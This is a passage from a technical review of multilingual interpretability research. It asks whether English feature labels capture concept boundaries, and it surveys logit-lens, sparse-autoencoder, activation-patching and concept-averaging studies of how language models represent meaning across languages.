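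**English can express the boundary, but the explainer's label leaves it out.** The explainer is given passages about summer skies and none about navy uniforms, but it writes "blue" because that is the usual word. In this case, asking for a longer label or rejecting labels that fail on hard negatives should help. A short Russian label should also help, because Russian has separate words for light and dark blue and the label would have to use one of them.

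Some related evidence suggests that the language of an explanation can change its content. In *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), models identified the parts of a text that supported their decisions, explaining themselves either in the language of the text or in English. Comprehensiveness measures how much a model's prediction weakens when researchers remove those parts. For Qwen2.5-7B on Hindi text, it was 0.719 with explanations in Hindi and 0.461 with explanations in English. Accuracy on the task hardly changed, so the model seems to have understood the text equally well but picked out less relevant evidence when explaining in English. This result is only suggestive for feature labels, because these models were explaining their own decisions, whereas a feature's explainer usually describes a different model.

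**The examples may not show the boundary.** An English passage about a blue car often doesn't indicate the shade. If the explainer sees only such passages, the language of the label should make no difference. Adding Russian passages, whose writers had to choose between *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue), should improve the labels in every language, including English. Collections such as XNLI and FLORES+, which *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* used, could supply these passages.

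Multilingual examples might not be enough for methods that also use a feature's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues project a feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary to see which words it promotes, and they got the best labels by combining this kind of evidence with examples that activate the feature. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), a study of informal language, found that features identified from Hebrew or Russian alone often still project to English words. An explainer given those words may be biased towards an English concept even when the examples are in Hebrew.

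The second and third explanations seem much more likely than a limit on what English can express, and both could apply to the same feature.

### Objections and replies

English speakers can say "light blue", but this counts only against the first hypothesis, that English cannot express the boundary. English labels can also quote foreign words. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* includes a description that quotes Spanish *más* and Italian *più*, both meaning "more".

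A harder objection is that models trained mainly on English may have learned English boundaries. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) suggests that the internal concepts of Llama 2 models are biased towards English. If so, "blue" might be exactly right for a blue feature, and a Russian label could introduce an error. The "don't stop" feature shows that a feature's boundary can differ from an English word's even within English, but not that any feature follows a Russian word's boundary. Whether features follow English boundaries probably depends on the model and its training text. *Do Llamas Work in English?* recommends experiments on colexification, which would help to settle the question.

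A further objection to labelling features in several languages is that English and Russian labels written by the same multilingual model aren't independent. Suppose its labels miss a boundary 40% of the time in each language. If the mistakes were independent, both labels would miss it only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). If the model makes the same mistakes in both languages, both labels miss it 40% of the time and the Russian label adds nothing. Agreement between the two labels is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Disagreement is more useful because it suggests a passage to test, and the feature's activity on that passage can show which label is wrong. Using a different labelling model for each language would make the labels more independent, but a difference between them might then come from the models instead of the languages.

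Finally, two labels may differ only because of translation noise. A Russian label might use *siniy* only because the explainer had to pick a word. Labels vary a lot even without translation, and Han and colleagues note that different models often explain the same feature differently. So a difference in wording proves very little. It starts to matter if the labels lead to different predictions, one set is more accurate, and the gap is larger than the gap between two English labels for the same feature.

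### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could distinguish between the hypotheses by varying the language of the examples and the language of the label separately. They would first choose shared features that respond to words for colours, body parts or relatives, without looking at existing labels. For each feature, they would give an explainer either English examples or a mixture of English and Russian ones, and it would write a label in English or Russian. It would also write a long English label and a second short English label from the same examples.

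A scorer would then test every label on the same minimal pairs, passages that differ in only one respect, such as a light blue scarf and a dark blue one. The explainer would not have seen any of these pairs. They would be in both languages, and the feature's measured activity would determine the right answers. In some pairs, both passages or neither should activate the feature, so that a label doesn't gain an advantage just by being narrow.

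For a feature that really does fire only on light blue, the hypotheses predict the following results:

| Label and examples | English cannot express the boundary | Explainer does not choose to | Examples do not reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short English label, English examples | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Long English label, English examples | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Short Russian label, English examples | Good | Good | Poor |
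| Short English label, mixed examples | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Short Russian label, mixed examples | Good | Good | Good |

Real results would probably be messier, since labels for different features may fail for different reasons. Another check would be to translate the Russian labels into English before scoring them. If the translations score as well as the originals, English can express the boundary.

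The second English label is the control. If a Russian label is 8 percentage points more accurate than the first English label, but the second English label is also 7 points more accurate than the first, the language has made little difference. To test whether explaining a feature in several languages helps, an English and a Russian label together should be compared with two English labels together, because a second label gives the scorer more information in any language. The experiment would also need dozens of features, because a gap of 8 points on one feature could easily be chance. With 100 passages, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05).

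A feature can also fail to fire for reasons unrelated to meaning. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examines features that don't fire on text similar to the examples that activate them. Karne cites earlier work in which rewriting a non-Latin language in Latin letters activated a largely different set of features. If a feature doesn't fire on one Russian sentence about a light blue scarf, the cause may therefore be chance or the Cyrillic script. To check for this, researchers would need several paraphrases of each sentence and evidence that the feature fires on other Russian text.

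No published study appears to have run this experiment. Karne comes closest, testing English labels on the same sentences in other languages and scripts, but doesn't compare them with labels written in another language. *Lost in Interpretation* varies the language of its explanations, but those explanations are of a model's decisions on a task, not its features.

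## Reading language and meaning from model activations

If a multilingual model translated everything it read into English words, labelling its features in English would lose little meaning. Researchers have looked for signs of this by reading activations partway through a model's computation. They have found English words there, often when neither the prompt nor the answer is in English. It is less clear that the model's concepts cover the same range of meaning as those words.

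### The logit lens

A language model passes each token's vector of activations through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model compares the result with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. If *h* is the final vector and *u*ₜ is the stored vector for token *t*, the token's score, or logit, is *u*ₜ · *h*. Its probability of coming next is

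*P*(*t*) = exp(*u*ₜ · *h*) / Σₛ exp(*u*ₛ · *h*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The vectors have the same length at every layer, so researchers can apply this last step early. The logit lens takes *h* from a middle layer, treats it as if it came from the final one, and lists the most probable tokens.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* illustrates this with a translation from French to Chinese:

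1. The prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word *fleur* ("flower") and a blank for the Chinese.
2. The model runs as usual, and the researchers save the last token's vector at every layer.
3. They convert each saved vector into token probabilities with the formula above.
4. They compare the probability of 花, the right answer, with that of "flower".

At the last layer, 花 comes first. At several middle layers "flower" does, although the English word appears nowhere in the prompt.

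A chart of the top token at each layer can make a preference for English look stronger than it is. If "flower" scored 9 at some layer and 花 scored 7, "flower" would be about seven times as probable (e² ≈ 7.4). The chart would show only "flower", even though the vector matched both words fairly well.

### English words inside Llama 2

That study used the three sizes of Llama 2, released in 2023. English made up 89.7% of their training text and Chinese 0.13%. The main test used 139 Chinese words, each a single token with a single-token English translation, so the lens directly gave a probability for both the word and its translation.

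Besides translation, the models did a cloze task, in which they filled in a missing word, such as the word for a ball, from a description of the thing it names. The whole prompt was in Chinese, so the task did not require another language. The pattern was the same in both tasks. Neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Then the probability of the English word rose sharply, while that of the Chinese word grew slowly before overtaking it and rising sharply in the last five layers.

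*Do Llamas Work in English?* argues against the conclusion that Llama 2 translates into English, works out the answer and translates back. It uses a second measurement, token energy, which is how closely a vector lines up with the vocabulary's stored vectors as a whole. An average token's own vector would score 100%. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the score stayed around 20% until layer 70, then climbed to 30% as Chinese words replaced English ones at the top of the list. So while English words ranked highest, most of the vector pointed in directions that had little to do with choosing the next word.

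The paper proposes that the middle layers work in a "concept space", which is closer to English words than to Chinese ones because so much of the model's training text was English. On this view, "flower" is the nearest available word to the concept, which need not be the English one. This interpretation fits the measurements well, but the researchers acknowledge that they understand little about how the concept space is organized. The tasks were also simple, and nearly all the test words were nouns.

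### Content words and function words

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, applied the lens to whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They had four models write 720 sentences and collected the English words the lens found as the models wrote each word. GPT-4o then picked the English word closest in meaning to the written word and graded the match from 1 to 5. They counted a word as passing through English if its match scored 4 (a close synonym) or 5 (an exact translation).

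When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, *eau*, *lac* and *soleil* passed through "water", "lake" and "sun", but *du* and *le* did not pass through English equivalents. This was typical. Nouns and verbs often passed through English in all four models, while prepositions, articles and other function words rarely did so in Llama and Aya. The overall rate was lower for models with more languages in their training, as the figures for Mandarin show:

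| Model | Training languages | Mandarin words passing through English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% |

The number of languages can't fully explain the difference, because Mixtral and Llama differ even on French and German, and both were trained on plenty of each. Schut and colleagues suggest that model size may matter too.

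These rates are also somewhat imprecise. The instructions for Dutch accept "how" as a match for *waarop* ("on which"), and for words like *water*, which Dutch and English spell the same way, nobody can tell which language the lens output is in. A close synonym also counts as much as an exact translation, which matters more for labels. The grading suited the question Schut and colleagues were asking, but it can't distinguish a concept that matches an English word's meaning exactly from one that differs slightly.

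In their second experiment, Schut and colleagues changed the activations as well as reading them. A steering vector for a topic is the difference between a model's average activations on sentences about the topic and its average activations on other sentences. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model writes pushes the text towards that topic. For 72 target words, they built steering vectors from sentences in each language and tried them on prompts in all the languages. They counted an output as a success if it contained the target word and didn't collapse into stuttering.

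Vectors built from English sentences generally worked better than vectors built from other languages, even for steering text in those languages. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from every language should work about equally well if the models used one universal space, and that the space must therefore be centred on English.

That may be too strong, because English vectors could just be less noisy. Models handle English best and split its words into fewer tokens. Llama's vocabulary has a single token for 55 of the 75 English words listed, but only 17 of the 64 German ones. Vectors for the same topic in different languages also had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. This looks to me like a largely shared space with some bias towards English.

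Their results on facts support the same conclusion. They blended a model's activations for "The capital of Canada is" with those for the same prompt in Dutch, French or German. The model remained about as accurate as it was in the two languages separately. Blending mainly changed the language of the answer, which was most likely to be English.

### Does the lens favour English?

The logit lens can return only tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it is somewhat like an explainer limited to one-word English labels. A concept with an unusual boundary would come out as an ordinary word. If an activation stood for Vietnamese *tay*, which covers both the hand and the arm, the lens might print "hand" or "arm", but not both at once. It also could not print "light blue", which is two tokens.

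Tokenization also favours English words in this comparison. The researchers picked test words that were single tokens in English, but in Llama 2's vocabulary only 13% of the Russian words, 43% of the German ones and 55% of the French ones were single tokens. When a word is split into several tokens, the researchers have to look for the first one in the lens's output, and many other words may share it. They allowed for this in their calculations, but they still suspect that the splitting affected the model itself. The Chinese test words were all single tokens. When the task was just to repeat a word, the probability of the Chinese words rose at the same time as that of the English words, while words in the other languages became more probable later.

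The bias also affects features. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* applied the lens directly to the directions of its language-specific features. In deeper layers, these directions promoted words in the feature's own language, but in shallower layers they often promoted English or mixed-language tokens.

*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that what is read from a model's activations depends on the tool used to read them. The paper studies fitted lenses, which use a map estimated from sample text to adjust a middle-layer vector before decoding it. In one test, Qwen3.5 9B received a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK. A lens fitted on English text decoded the activations at one layer as "London", while a lens fitted on Chinese text decoded the same activations as 伦敦.

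On Ministral 3 8B, lenses fitted on English and Chinese text disagreed about the top token for 64–100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language disagreed for only 1–10%. The plain logit lens is not fitted on sample text, so it avoids this problem. But it relies entirely on the vocabulary's stored vectors, and there is no obvious reason to treat the language of its top token as the true one.

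He and colleagues also looked for what "London" and 伦敦 have in common. They trained an SAE on the stored token vectors, so that each token became a combination of features. The score *u*ₜ · *h* then splits into a contribution from each feature, plus a constant and a small error. The same feature contributed most to both "London" and 伦敦. Across all cases where the English and Chinese lenses produced different tokens, the same feature contributed most to both tokens 44% of the time on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral. In many of these cases, therefore, the lenses differed in which language's word they produced, but part of the meaning stayed the same.

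The words the lens shows aren't always English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) used it on models answering science questions in English. A model that reasons in Japanese showed mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers, while two others showed many Chinese tokens. The paper calls the lens evidence suggestive, not causal, which seems right for all of these studies.

### Features for a single language

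SAEs avoid the vocabulary problem, because researchers can record when a feature fires without putting a word to it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* used them to look for features specific to one of 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B. Its method, SAE-LAPE, starts with the share of tokens in each language on which a feature is active. It then rescales these shares to add up to 1 and calculates their entropy:

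*H* = −Σₖ *p′*ₖ ln *p′*ₖ

Here *p′*ₖ is the rescaled share for language *k*, and lower entropy means a more language-specific feature. Suppose there are only three languages, and a feature is active on 40% of Russian tokens, 5% of Bulgarian tokens and 5% of English tokens. The rescaled shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is about 0.64. A feature equally active in all three would have an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10.

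To qualify, a feature also had to be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in some language. In every other language, the share of tokens it was active on had to be less than half the maximum. The invented Russian feature would pass if it fired in enough examples, since 5% is well under 20%. Out of about two million features, 540 passed.

Most of the 540 features that belonged to only one language were in the middle and late layers. Another 503 features met the frequency requirement but belonged to more than one language. Those shared by two to eight languages were also mostly in the middle and late layers, while those shared by nine or more were concentrated in the early and middle layers. This fits the idea that a model's processing starts out general and becomes more language-specific closer to the output.

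However, the 503 is not a count of shared concepts. The filter would discard a feature for "blue", because it would never fire on 10% of tokens in any normal text. The features that pass are probably closer to grammar, common word endings and style.

GPT-4.1 wrote a label for each of the 540 features based on the 40 passages where the feature was most active. The scoring test used 50 active passages, spread across the range of activity, and 50 inactive ones. Median accuracy was 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, in line with other SAEs. Precision averaged 0.85 but recall only 0.64, so the labels tended to be too narrow, which is a common problem when labels are based only on the most active passages.

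Some labels describe what activates a feature most strongly and leave out nearly everything else that activates it. Two Korean features are labelled as recognizing King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, and a Thai one as recognizing the word "Thailand". But each of these features fires in at least 98% of the examples in its language, and nearly all of those must be about something else. Similarly, a feature supposedly specific to Japanese was strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words.

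The inactive passages probably also made the detection test easier. If a feature fires in almost every Russian example, most passages where it is inactive will be in other languages, so the label "Russian text" could score quite well. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether a label correctly separates active from inactive passages within a language.

### The effect of script

Many language-specific features seem to depend on how a language is written. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) rewrote sentences in Latin letters without changing the words or their order. Hindi नदी ("river"), for example, becomes *nadī*, or *nadi* without the accent mark. They then used SAE-LAPE and the older method it is based on to find the features and neurons associated with each version.

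The feature overlap between the original and the romanized text was typically below 0.3, and the overlap between romanized text and English was close to zero. So most of the features for romanized Hindi differed from those for ordinary Hindi and for English. Even removing the accent marks changed most of the feature set. Shuffling the words of a sentence changed much less of it, and the overlap with the original often stayed above 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai and several other languages with distinctive scripts.

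Verma and colleagues tested whether the overlap was low because the models didn't understand romanized text. They used larger models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which could translate romanized sentences reasonably well, and the overlap was still low. These models evidently use different language-specific features for similar tasks, depending on the script.

Verma and colleagues' results show that language-specific features follow script closely. But they selected features that respond mainly to one language, which would have excluded a feature that fires on rivers in both Hindi and English. The results therefore do not show whether such a shared feature would still fire on *nadī*, the Hindi word for "river" written in Latin script.

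### When a model settles on a language

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, intervened on a model's activations to find where its output language is determined. They chose sentences that a model translates well in one direction (e.g. Hindi to English) but badly in another (e.g. Kashmiri to Chinese). They then copied the last token's activations, one layer at a time, from the successful run into the failing one, a technique called activation patching.

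The copied activations carry information about both the language and the sentence. To separate the two, Qian and Scherrer also copied activations from a successful run on an unrelated sentence. Any effect these activations have cannot depend on the particular sentence's content.

In Gemma 3 4B, activations from translations into English began to switch the output to English at about layer 16. The unrelated donor worked just as well as the matching one. One layer later, the matching donor pulled ahead. On a reading test with four options per question, copying from the same question in a language the model handled well raised accuracy from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. An unrelated donor stayed at 0.26, about what guessing would give. Signs of a specific language other than English appeared much later. Two other models went through the same stages in the same order:

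| Model | Number of layers | English default | Content | Specific other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The last column comes from pairs of closely related languages, Norwegian with Swedish and Ukrainian with Russian. It is the least reliable, because patching changed the language of only a small minority of these outputs. In Llama, the English and content stages also overlapped more than in the other two models.

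The timing suggests another explanation for the "flower" result. A middle-layer vector might combine a concept with a push towards English that is the same for every sentence. The logit lens would then print "flower" even if the concept matched 花 equally well. Qian and Scherrer didn't test individual words, so this is only a possibility. If it is right, English words in the middle layers are better evidence of the model's default output language than of the boundaries of its concepts.

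### Activity and function

Researchers can learn which kinds of text activate a feature by recording its activity on carefully chosen examples, but these recordings are much weaker evidence of how the feature affects the model's behavior.

A feature can reliably indicate that a model is about to write Swedish without causing it to do so. Qian and Scherrer found that copying whole activations switched 76–97% of Gemma's outputs to English, but adding and removing the SAE features they had identified for the languages involved left the share of English outputs at its normal 0–5%. For the related languages, 50 features accounted for 91–95% of the difference between the two sets of activations, yet changing the features they selected from these 50 didn't switch the language. Even copying the whole activation switched it in only 6–7% of cases, perhaps because the output language depends on other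 tokens in the prompt.

The same could be true of meaning. Suppose a feature fires on both "blue" and *siniy* (dark blue). In English, it might be the main feature that leads the model to write about the sky or the sea. In Russian, other features might have that effect, and removing this one might change nothing. Its recorded activity would look the same in both cases. Schut and colleagues similarly distinguish concepts that a model encodes from concepts that it uses when generating text.

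*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* provides a hint of such differences in features that are active across all 15 languages. The researchers suppressed these features and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity rose in every language, but at the strongest setting it rose by about 10% in English (from 40.1 to 44.1) and 25% in Chinese (from 49.4 to 61.8), although the researchers describe the effect as even across languages. The features might fire more often in Chinese, or the model might have fewer alternatives to them there. Distinguishing between these explanations would require changing one feature at a time, on sentences with the same meaning, and comparing the effect on the output in each language.

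## Experiments that swap concepts between languages

Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, but changed groups of features instead of single features. According to the summary in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), when the model had to give the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same core features for smallness and for opposites became active, and the model answered in the language of the question.

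### The opposite of "small"

The researchers gave the model the same unfinished sentence in English, French and Chinese. The missing word was the opposite of "small", and the sentence ended with an opening quotation mark, so the next word had to be the answer. For each language, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram that estimates how strongly each feature influenced other features and the answer. They pruned the graphs to the most influential features.

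The graphs had much the same structure in all three languages. Features for small size fired on "small", *petit* and 小. Features for opposites fired at the end of the prompt, and the two groups together activated features that promote words for "large". Other features responded to the language of the prompt and made words in that language more likely as the answer.

An attribution graph is only an estimate, so the researchers checked it by suppressing some features while the model ran and activating others in their place:

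| What they changed | Features they suppressed | Features they activated | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Opposite" features, in the middle layers | "Synonym" features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| Operand | Small-size features, on the word for "small" | Heat features from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
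| Output language | Features for the prompt's language, in the first few layers | Features for another language | The opposite of "small", in the other language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This is stronger evidence that the languages share these features than a record of where they fire.

However, the synonym swap required a strong intervention. The researchers set the synonym features to about six times their activation in the original synonym prompt, and the answer changed at about four times. They call this strength unnatural, so the swap is better evidence of what the features can do than of what they normally do. The answer changed at about the same strength in all three languages, which is reassuring because features that were mainly English would probably have needed a stronger intervention in French and Chinese.

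The swaps are also a coarse test of meaning. French *chaud* covers both "hot" and "warm". Activating the heat features should produce "cold" in English and *froid* in French whether their range matches "hot" or *chaud*. So the experiment shows that the languages share features related to heat, but not whether those features also cover "warm".

### How much do the languages share?

The researchers identified 27 features in the parts of the graphs they considered multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Some of the missing features may have fallen just below the cut-off in one language. Still, a feature active in several languages can evidently matter much more to the answer in some of them than in others.

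The researchers also measured overlap on a wider range of text. They took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that fired anywhere in each version. They calculated the overlap (the Jaccard index) for each layer and pair of languages, and used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as the baseline.

Features near the beginning and end of the model were mostly language-specific, while those in the middle were much more likely to be shared. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The difference between the models was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that do not share an alphabet.

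This measure provides little information about individual words. A feature that fired on "sky" in an English paragraph and on the word for "sea" in its Chinese translation would count as shared. The baseline corrects for features that fire on almost any text, but not for features that respond to different parts of the same topic.

The shared features for "large" often had stronger direct effects on English words than on French or Chinese ones. The French and Chinese words relied more on extra features for producing a word in a particular language. English quotation marks promoted the English word indirectly, by suppressing features that would otherwise inhibit it. The researchers describe a multilingual representation with English as its default output, which is similar to the English-leaning concept space in Llama 2. A feature can therefore promote English words most strongly even when its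 meaning is shared across languages.

Attempts to change the output language through features have had mixed results in other models. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports that activating a language's features can shift the output towards that language. Qian and Scherrer could not switch the output to English this way, but they changed only three to seven hand-checked features per layer, and only at the last token. Other features or earlier tokens may therefore have kept the output in the original language.

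### Number, gender and tense

English, French and Chinese all have a word for "small", but languages differ in which grammatical categories they mark, so grammar is a harder test of whether features are shared. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared grammatical features in 23 languages. They compared Llama 3 8B, which was trained mainly on English text, with Aya 23 8B, which was designed for those 23 languages.

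They trained an SAE on the middle layer of each model. Then, for every grammatical category and language, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether, say, a French sentence contains a plural. To find out which SAE features each probe relied on, they used attribution patching. This estimates the effect of changing a feature without running the model again for every feature:

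effect ≈ (∂*m*/∂*a*) × (*a*₂ − *a*₁)

Here *m* is the probe's score, ∂*m*/∂*a* is how steeply the score rises with the feature's activation, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the activations on two contrasting sentences. If the slope is 0.5 and the activation falls from 6 to 2, the estimated effect on the score is −2. Brinkmann and colleagues averaged the slope over several points between the two activations, which makes the estimate more accurate.

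The 32 most influential features for each probe were compared across languages. The overlap for a category was as high as 50%. For two languages, this would mean sharing about 21 of the 32 features, out of 43 distinct features in the two sets combined (21/43 ≈ 0.49). One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender, but features shared this widely were rare. Most of the influential features mattered in only a few languages.

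The SAEs may make features look slightly more shared across languages than they are. Brinkmann and colleagues trained them on the Pile, which is mostly English, so features specific to other languages were less likely to enter the dictionary. They also measured how well the model predicted text when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations. On a scale from 0 (as bad as deleting the activations) to 1 (as good as keeping them), the Llama SAE scored 0.93 for English and French but 0.81 for Chinese.

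The ablation test measured how well the probes still worked after features were removed. Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages reduced the performance of Llama's probes to 61% on average, which is close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%, which suggests that the probes relied mostly on a small number of highly multilingual features.

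Probes are separate from the model, though, and Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had less effect on the model's writing. They therefore also changed features while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They set a single feature to a multiple of its highest recorded activation, for example to turn a present-tense sentence into a past-tense one. They then ran the model on the finished translation with no features changed and used the probes to judge the result.

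Editing one feature was often enough to change the tense, number or gender, usually without affecting the other categories. For some categories, though, editing one feature often wasn't enough. On more natural sentences, some edits failed or produced nonsense, and the researchers had to adjust the strength of the edits for each category and language. This suggests that the features are shared but are better connected to some languages' grammar than to others'.

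### Categories that English barely marks

English marks number and tense, but it marks gender on only a few words, such as "he" and "she". French and German give every noun a gender, and the two languages often differ. The moon is masculine in German (*der Mond*) and feminine in French (*la lune*). A feature for masculine gender could therefore fire on the German word but not the French one, even though they mean the same thing, and no ordinary English word makes that distinction.

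The probes suggest that the models have features for this kind of gender, since the probes were trained on annotated sentences full of ordinary nouns. The main translation test can't confirm this, because its gender examples are about people, with names such as Louis and Charlotte, or Lukas and Hannah, followed by the words for "he" or "she". English marks this part of grammatical gender too, so a feature for male people could pass the test as easily as a feature for masculine nouns.

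On English text, a masculine feature would presumably fire on words like "he" and "his", so an explainer given only English examples might label it "male pronouns". That label would be accurate for English but miss most of what the feature does in German. The explainer would need German examples to describe the feature fully, but it could still write the label in English, as "masculine nouns, adjectives and pronouns".

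Some features may not match standard grammatical categories. The sets of shared features for different categories overlapped by 13.9% on average, but those for masculine gender and singular number overlapped by 40.6%. French *il* ("he") is both masculine and singular, so a feature that responds to such words could belong to both sets. The label "masculine" or "singular" would be too broad for that feature.

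Brinkmann and colleagues point out that languages can use the same category differently, so sharing features could introduce biases. They also think it reasonable to assume that models trained mainly on English have concepts biased towards English usage. Their results show that features can cover categories English barely marks, but the boundaries of those features could still be biased towards English.

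### Moving a concept from one translation to another

Activation patching copies whole activations from one run into another, so it doesn't depend on an SAE. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used it in *Separating Tongue from Thought* to test whether a model represents a concept separately from the language that expresses it.

Their prompts gave Llama 2 7B five words with translations, then one more word to translate. A typical experiment worked like this:

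1. In the source run, the model translates the German word for "book" into Italian.
2. In the target run, it translates the French word for "lemon" into Chinese.
3. The researchers copy the last token's activations at one layer of the source run into the same layer of the target run.
4. They measure the probability of "lemon" and "book", each in Chinese and in Italian.

Copying at any layer up to 11 made little difference, and the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon". Copying at layers 12 to 16 changed the answer to *limone*, Italian for "lemon", and copying at later layers changed it to *libro*, Italian for "book". The output language therefore reached the last token before the concept did, and the researchers could change the language without changing the concept.

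This order partly agrees with Qian and Scherrer, who found that some output languages emerge only after the content. Those were mostly closely related languages or languages in non-Latin scripts. Widely used languages in Latin script, like the Italian in this experiment, switched earlier.

Being able to change the language separately does not prove that the concept is independent of language. The model might still represent a specifically German "book" and translate that into Italian. Dumas and colleagues reasoned that averaging could distinguish between the two possibilities. Suppose the activation vector for a word is the sum of a concept part *z*_C and a language part *z*ᵢ. The average over *k* prompts about the same concept in different languages is then

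(1/*k*) Σᵢ (*z*_C + *z*ᵢ) = *z*_C + (1/*k*) Σᵢ *z*ᵢ

Averaging a concept's vectors across languages keeps the concept part intact while blending the language parts. If the concept had no separate part, the average would mix incompatible vectors, and the model should translate the concept badly.

To test this, they averaged the activations for "book" over prompts that translated it from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into various other languages. While the model translated the French word for "lemon" into Chinese, they replaced that word's activations with this average at a chosen layer and every later one. The model answered with the Chinese word for "book", as long as the replacement began by about layer 15. It gave that word a higher probability than when the activations came from a single pair of languages.

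Averaging over different prompts for one pair of languages did not bring the same improvement, so the variety of languages seems to matter. Dumas and colleagues compare averaging across languages to a majority vote, since a model may represent a concept poorly when given the word in one language but is less likely to do so in all of them. They found the same improvement from averaging across languages in several other models.

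They also had models write definitions of these averaged concepts in English, French and Chinese. Llama 2 7B's definitions were about as close to dictionary definitions as those it wrote when given the word itself, or slightly closer. This resembles labelling a feature, except that the model is describing its own activations. A definition that is slightly too broad would still be very similar to the right one, so this similarity score is a weak test of where a concept's boundaries lie.

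The translation test is also weak in this respect. The concepts came from a list of 200 picturable words, which most languages probably name in similar ways. The scoring accepted any listed word for a concept, so German *Katze* (cat) and *Kater* (tomcat) both counted as "cat". If the averaged concept had the narrower meaning of *Kater*, the score would not have shown it.

Dumas and colleagues mention the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature, as the kind of concept they did not test. Such words may give different results, because in the emotion vocabulary that Jung and colleagues studied, words with no single-word equivalent tended to be less similar to their nearest neighbour in the other language.

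### The same test during training

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the averaging experiment with a wider range of words. They used 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM 1.7B, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Their 398 concepts come from Multi-SimLex, a word list with human translations. All are nouns, but they include abstract and rare ones.

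For a translation from French to English, the researchers averaged a concept's activations over 42 language pairs that excluded both French and English. The pairs were drawn from Spanish, Chinese, Polish, Russian, Estonian, Finnish and Cantonese. The researchers inserted this average while the model was translating a different concept, and counted the answer as correct if the model produced the whole expected word, not just its first token.

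Even early in training, translations from the averaged activations were about as accurate as ordinary translations, or better, for most language pairs. The gains were largest when the output was English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian.

As a comparison, Körner and colleagues took activations from a prompt in which the model only had to copy an English word. These worked best for English output, especially at first, but for Chinese and Russian output, activations averaged over other languages did as well or better. This is some of the better evidence that the shared concepts are not English words, at least for EuroLLM, whose training text was between a third and a half English. If they were, English activations should have been the best source for every output language.

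Native speakers then classified the answers that didn't match the expected word. Apart from synonyms, which counted as correct, the main kinds of answer were:

| Relation to the expected word | Expected word | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Broader | liquor | drink |
| Narrower | insect | honeybee |
| Another member of the same category | skirt | dress |
| Related idea | archer | arrow |
| Different grammatical form | actor | actress |
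| Same word, not translated | culture | *cultura* |
| Unrelated | aunt | sheep |

More answers were related to the expected word than unrelated to it. Broader words were more common than narrower ones, and Körner and colleagues think the model tends to produce a general term when a concept is poorly aligned. The averaged activations can therefore contain roughly the right meaning but with the wrong scope. Answering "drink" instead of "liquor" is the same kind of mistake as labelling a feature "blue" when it fires only on light blue.

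The meanings became more precise late in training. In the last tenth of training, the developers added translations between many languages, instead of mainly to and from English. Exact matches then increased more than synonyms did. The developers also added more high-quality text at that point, so the translations may not fully explain the improvement.

### "Attorney" or "avocado"

Körner and colleagues found that averaging activations sometimes changed which sense of a word the model translated. French *avocat* means both "attorney" and "avocado". In ordinary translation, the model gave "avocado" where the word list had "attorney", but with the averaged activations it gave "attorney". Its translation of Spanish *mañana* changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". With averaging, the model also translated French *tour* as the expected "tower" instead of copying it into English as "tour".

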